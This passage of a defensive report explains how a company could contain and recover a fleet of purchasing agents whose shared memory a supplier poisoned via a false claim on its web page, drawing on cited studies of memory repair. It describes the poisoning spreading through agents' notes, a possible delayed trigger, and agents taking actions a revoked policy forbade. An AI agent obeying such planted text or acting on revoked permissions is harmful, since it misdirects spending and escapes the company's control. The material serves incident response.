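If the money runs out after step 3, K can still influence the choice between approved suppliers, and nobody would detect a direct edit to the store. The company could reduce the damage by lowering the amount agents may spend without approval. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that checking every output is impractical when many agents work in parallel, and that users may approve requests without reading them. Approval therefore makes most sense for large or irreversible payments.

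### Stopping the agents and preserving evidence

Suppose K adds its false claim to its page on 3 May. On 4 May agent 12 saves a note about the claim, and on 10 June a buyer notices that K is winning too many orders. By then other agents have read the note, written their own versions and passed them on.

Research offers little guidance on restoring a compromised fleet. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, found that only 27 of 435 works provided a way to roll memory back. None of the works it coded reported how well recovery worked or what resources it required. A few studies have since measured repair, but none on a large fleet.

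The company should first make the memory store read-only and block the agents' outgoing messages and orders. Otherwise the agents may keep creating poisoned notes while investigators look for the old ones. The company should also stop scheduled tasks and queued orders, and staff can place urgent orders by hand. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that steps like these can break an attack even before defenders fully understand it.

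*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents that use tools, recommends revoking credentials, blocking outgoing traffic, freezing queues and taking a snapshot of each sandbox. It also advises keeping logs, conversations, retrieved material and copies of memory. The company should save these before anyone deletes a note, because that note may be the only link between K's page and its descendants. Copies of the instruction files and K's page are also useful. Investigators should record a hash of each copy on a separate machine.

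### Why deleting the original entry isn't enough

Deletion can work if the company acts early. In one experiment, Gao deleted the poisoned entry and had the agent search its memory again, and more than 90% of the poisoned responses became clean. The test started from a known poisoned entry, so it is weak evidence of how well deletion would work in a store where other agents have been rewriting the claim for five weeks.

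In that case, deleting agent 12's note leaves in place the copies and summaries other agents made from it. In MemoryDojo, some sessions retrieved later poisoned entries but not the original. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* adds that search indices can bring contamination back after an apparent clean-up.

Links between entries can also bring in poisoned text that a search did not return. Yang and colleagues describe a search in Memora that returned 12 facts, none of them poisoned. The program then added seven longer records linked to those facts, and one contained the attacker's text. An investigator who checked only the direct search results would have missed it.

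Information can survive without a complete copy. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tests whether an agent can reconstruct deleted information from the parts that remain. In one test, none of the 1,248 memory states checked contained the full item, but agents that had once stored it reconstructed it exactly in 62–99% of cases, depending on the model and data. Agents that had never seen the item couldn't reconstruct it. Recovery fell to zero when the program deleted everything recorded as derived from the item. The test relied on a complete record of which data was derived from which, and a real fleet may not have one.

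For example, K's page might be the source of two other notes, one saying that K holds a certain certificate and one saying that the company prefers suppliers with that certificate. An agent could combine them to conclude again that K is a preferred supplier, even after the note saying so was deleted.

### Tracing the descendants

To find the descendants, investigators start from K's page and follow the logs forward to every note, message and order that used it. Most of the work after 3 May never involved K's page, so they shouldn't assume that all of it is contaminated.

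In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a program that does this for a single agent. It draws a graph of which memories led to which claims, plans, actions and new memories, then follows the links forward from a memory known to be faulty. It keeps results that an unaffected source also supports, removes the faulty memory, and repeats the steps needed for a correct answer.

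The researchers tested it with GPT-4o on 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support. They counted a case as recovered if the agent then gave the right answer, and reran the request with the repaired memory to see whether the error came back. The last column below multiplies the recovery rate by the share of recovered cases that stayed correct.

| Method | Recovered at first | Error returned, among recovered cases | Recovered and stayed correct |
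|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the memories the agent retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% |
| Erase all memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% |
| Let a language model plan the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% |
| Trace links and repeat selected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% |
| Trace links and repeat nearly all steps | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% |

The tracing method had the best initial recovery, but the language model's repairs lasted better. Repeating nearly all the steps gave the best lasting result but needed 24 model calls per case instead of about six. For a fleet that approves payments, the extra calls are probably worth the money.

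These results provide less evidence about descendants than the method suggests. Of 143 memories that might have inherited an error, the program classified 141 as having other support, and it quarantined none. It counts one unaffected source as enough, even if that source supports only part of a note. A note that K delivers on time and has preferred status could therefore survive because a genuine delivery record supports the first claim. A person should read such mixed notes.

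The method also starts from a correct diagnosis and complete logs, and Wang and colleagues tested it on single agents. In a fleet, the graph would also have to include messages between agents.

Agents shouldn't do the clean-up alone. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could repair their memory after a successful poisoning. On average across 24 combinations of agent, model and memory system, the agents removed the poison in 86.3% of cases, kept all the useful memories that the test required in 62.5%, and did both in only 56.1%. The rate for doing both ranged from 21% to 93%. The lowest and highest rates both came from combinations that used A-MEM, so choosing a particular memory system doesn't guarantee a good repair.

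*SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 models on ten compromised computers, and none found and fixed every problem on even one machine. The models did reasonably well with problems that had triggered an alert, but often failed to look for others. *AIR* (2026) proposes building containment and recovery into the agent's own loop, which could help with small incidents. After a fleet-wide attack, a person should still approve the repair, because the attacker may be influencing the agents that propose it.

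### Revoking writers and restoring the files

Next, the company revokes the access of every writer that may have been compromised, including import jobs. If Agent 12 merely accepted the content of K's page, a new key wouldn't stop it from doing so again, so the company has to block the page or change what agents may save from it. If malware ran on a machine, the company has to replace every credential on that machine.

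The restore point should predate the first exposure, not just the first suspicious order. In the example, this means using a backup from 2 May, because one from 20 May would contain agent 12's note and perhaps dozens of notes derived from it. The instruction files and skills should also come from approved versions dated 2 May or earlier, since an agent may have copied K's claim into one of them.

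A full rollback can delete many useful notes. If the fleet saves 500 notes a day, going back 38 days removes 19,000. If only 60 of them came from K's page, the company would also lose the other 18,940, including warnings about late deliveries and corrections to old prices.

It can recover many of them based on where they came from. It can reload prices and delivery dates from company systems, and staff can restore notes whose logs show no link to K's page. *memorywire* (2026) tested seven recovery procedures on a store with 30 poisoned entries. It gave each procedure a single score from 0 to 1, based on how much poison it removed, how much useful memory it kept and how well it prevented the poison from returning. Deleting entries from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64. But no automatic procedure that kept the useful memories could remove instructions embedded in otherwise legitimate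 notes from trusted sources, so a person reviewed those notes.

A rollback also restores decisions that the company has since reversed. If the purchasing department suspended another supplier on 15 May, the restored store still lists that supplier as approved. Attackers seek the same effect in a rollback attack. The company therefore has to reapply all suspensions and withdrawn permissions before any agent restarts. It should also sign a record of the rollback, because the tamper check will otherwise report the shortened history as an attack.

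Marking an old permission as invalid may not stop agents from acting on it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five memory systems that held an old policy and its replacement. Two returned the old policy even though they had marked it as revoked, one by default and the other only with a changed setting. Both ranked it above the new one. In 43.1% of 1,620 trials, agents then took the action that the new policy prohibited.

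Telling the agents to ignore outdated facts only reduced this to 37.2%, because the text they received didn't show which policy was outdated. Filtering out revoked entries during the search reduced it to zero. Provenance checks don't catch the problem, since the old policy is a genuine company record.

Several systems also failed to recognise a revocation when Shen and colleagues described it in ordinary text, so the company can't rely on a new note saying that K has no preferred status. As an acceptance test, staff should ask ordinary purchasing questions and check that the revoked status doesn't appear in the text that reaches the agent.

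Restoring files doesn't undo events outside the fleet. Staff have to review the orders, payments and emails from 3 May onwards, cancel what they can and tell the people affected. They should also mark the suspicious orders in the order history, because agents may otherwise treat five weeks of purchases from K as evidence that the company prefers it.

### Restarting in groups

The company can restart 20 agents first, with new credentials and their own copy of the restored store. Together, these agents should handle every kind of purchase that the attack affected. They must not exchange messages or synchronise memory with agents that still hold the old data, or the poisoned data could return within minutes.

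Before these agents place real orders, staff rerun the tasks that went wrong, along with other purchases in which K competes. Finding no sign of the attacker's influence in 300 varied tasks would put an upper limit of about 1% on its true rate, as in step 3. Staff should also check the store for new notes that repeat K's claim.

If the first group passes, the company can restart 100 agents next and then the rest, using the same charts and comparison groups as before the attack. A delayed trigger could stay inactive until after any trial ends, so the extra checks should continue for some weeks after all 400 agents have restarted.

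If the claim reappears, investigators need to find out whether it came from a restored note, a message or a new visit to K's page. The company should stop the affected group again and fix that route before restarting it, because cleaning the store again would leave the route open. *SoK* recommends turning each incident into a permanent test. The company could keep K's original page in an isolated environment and test new models and memory systems on it before deploying them to the fleet.
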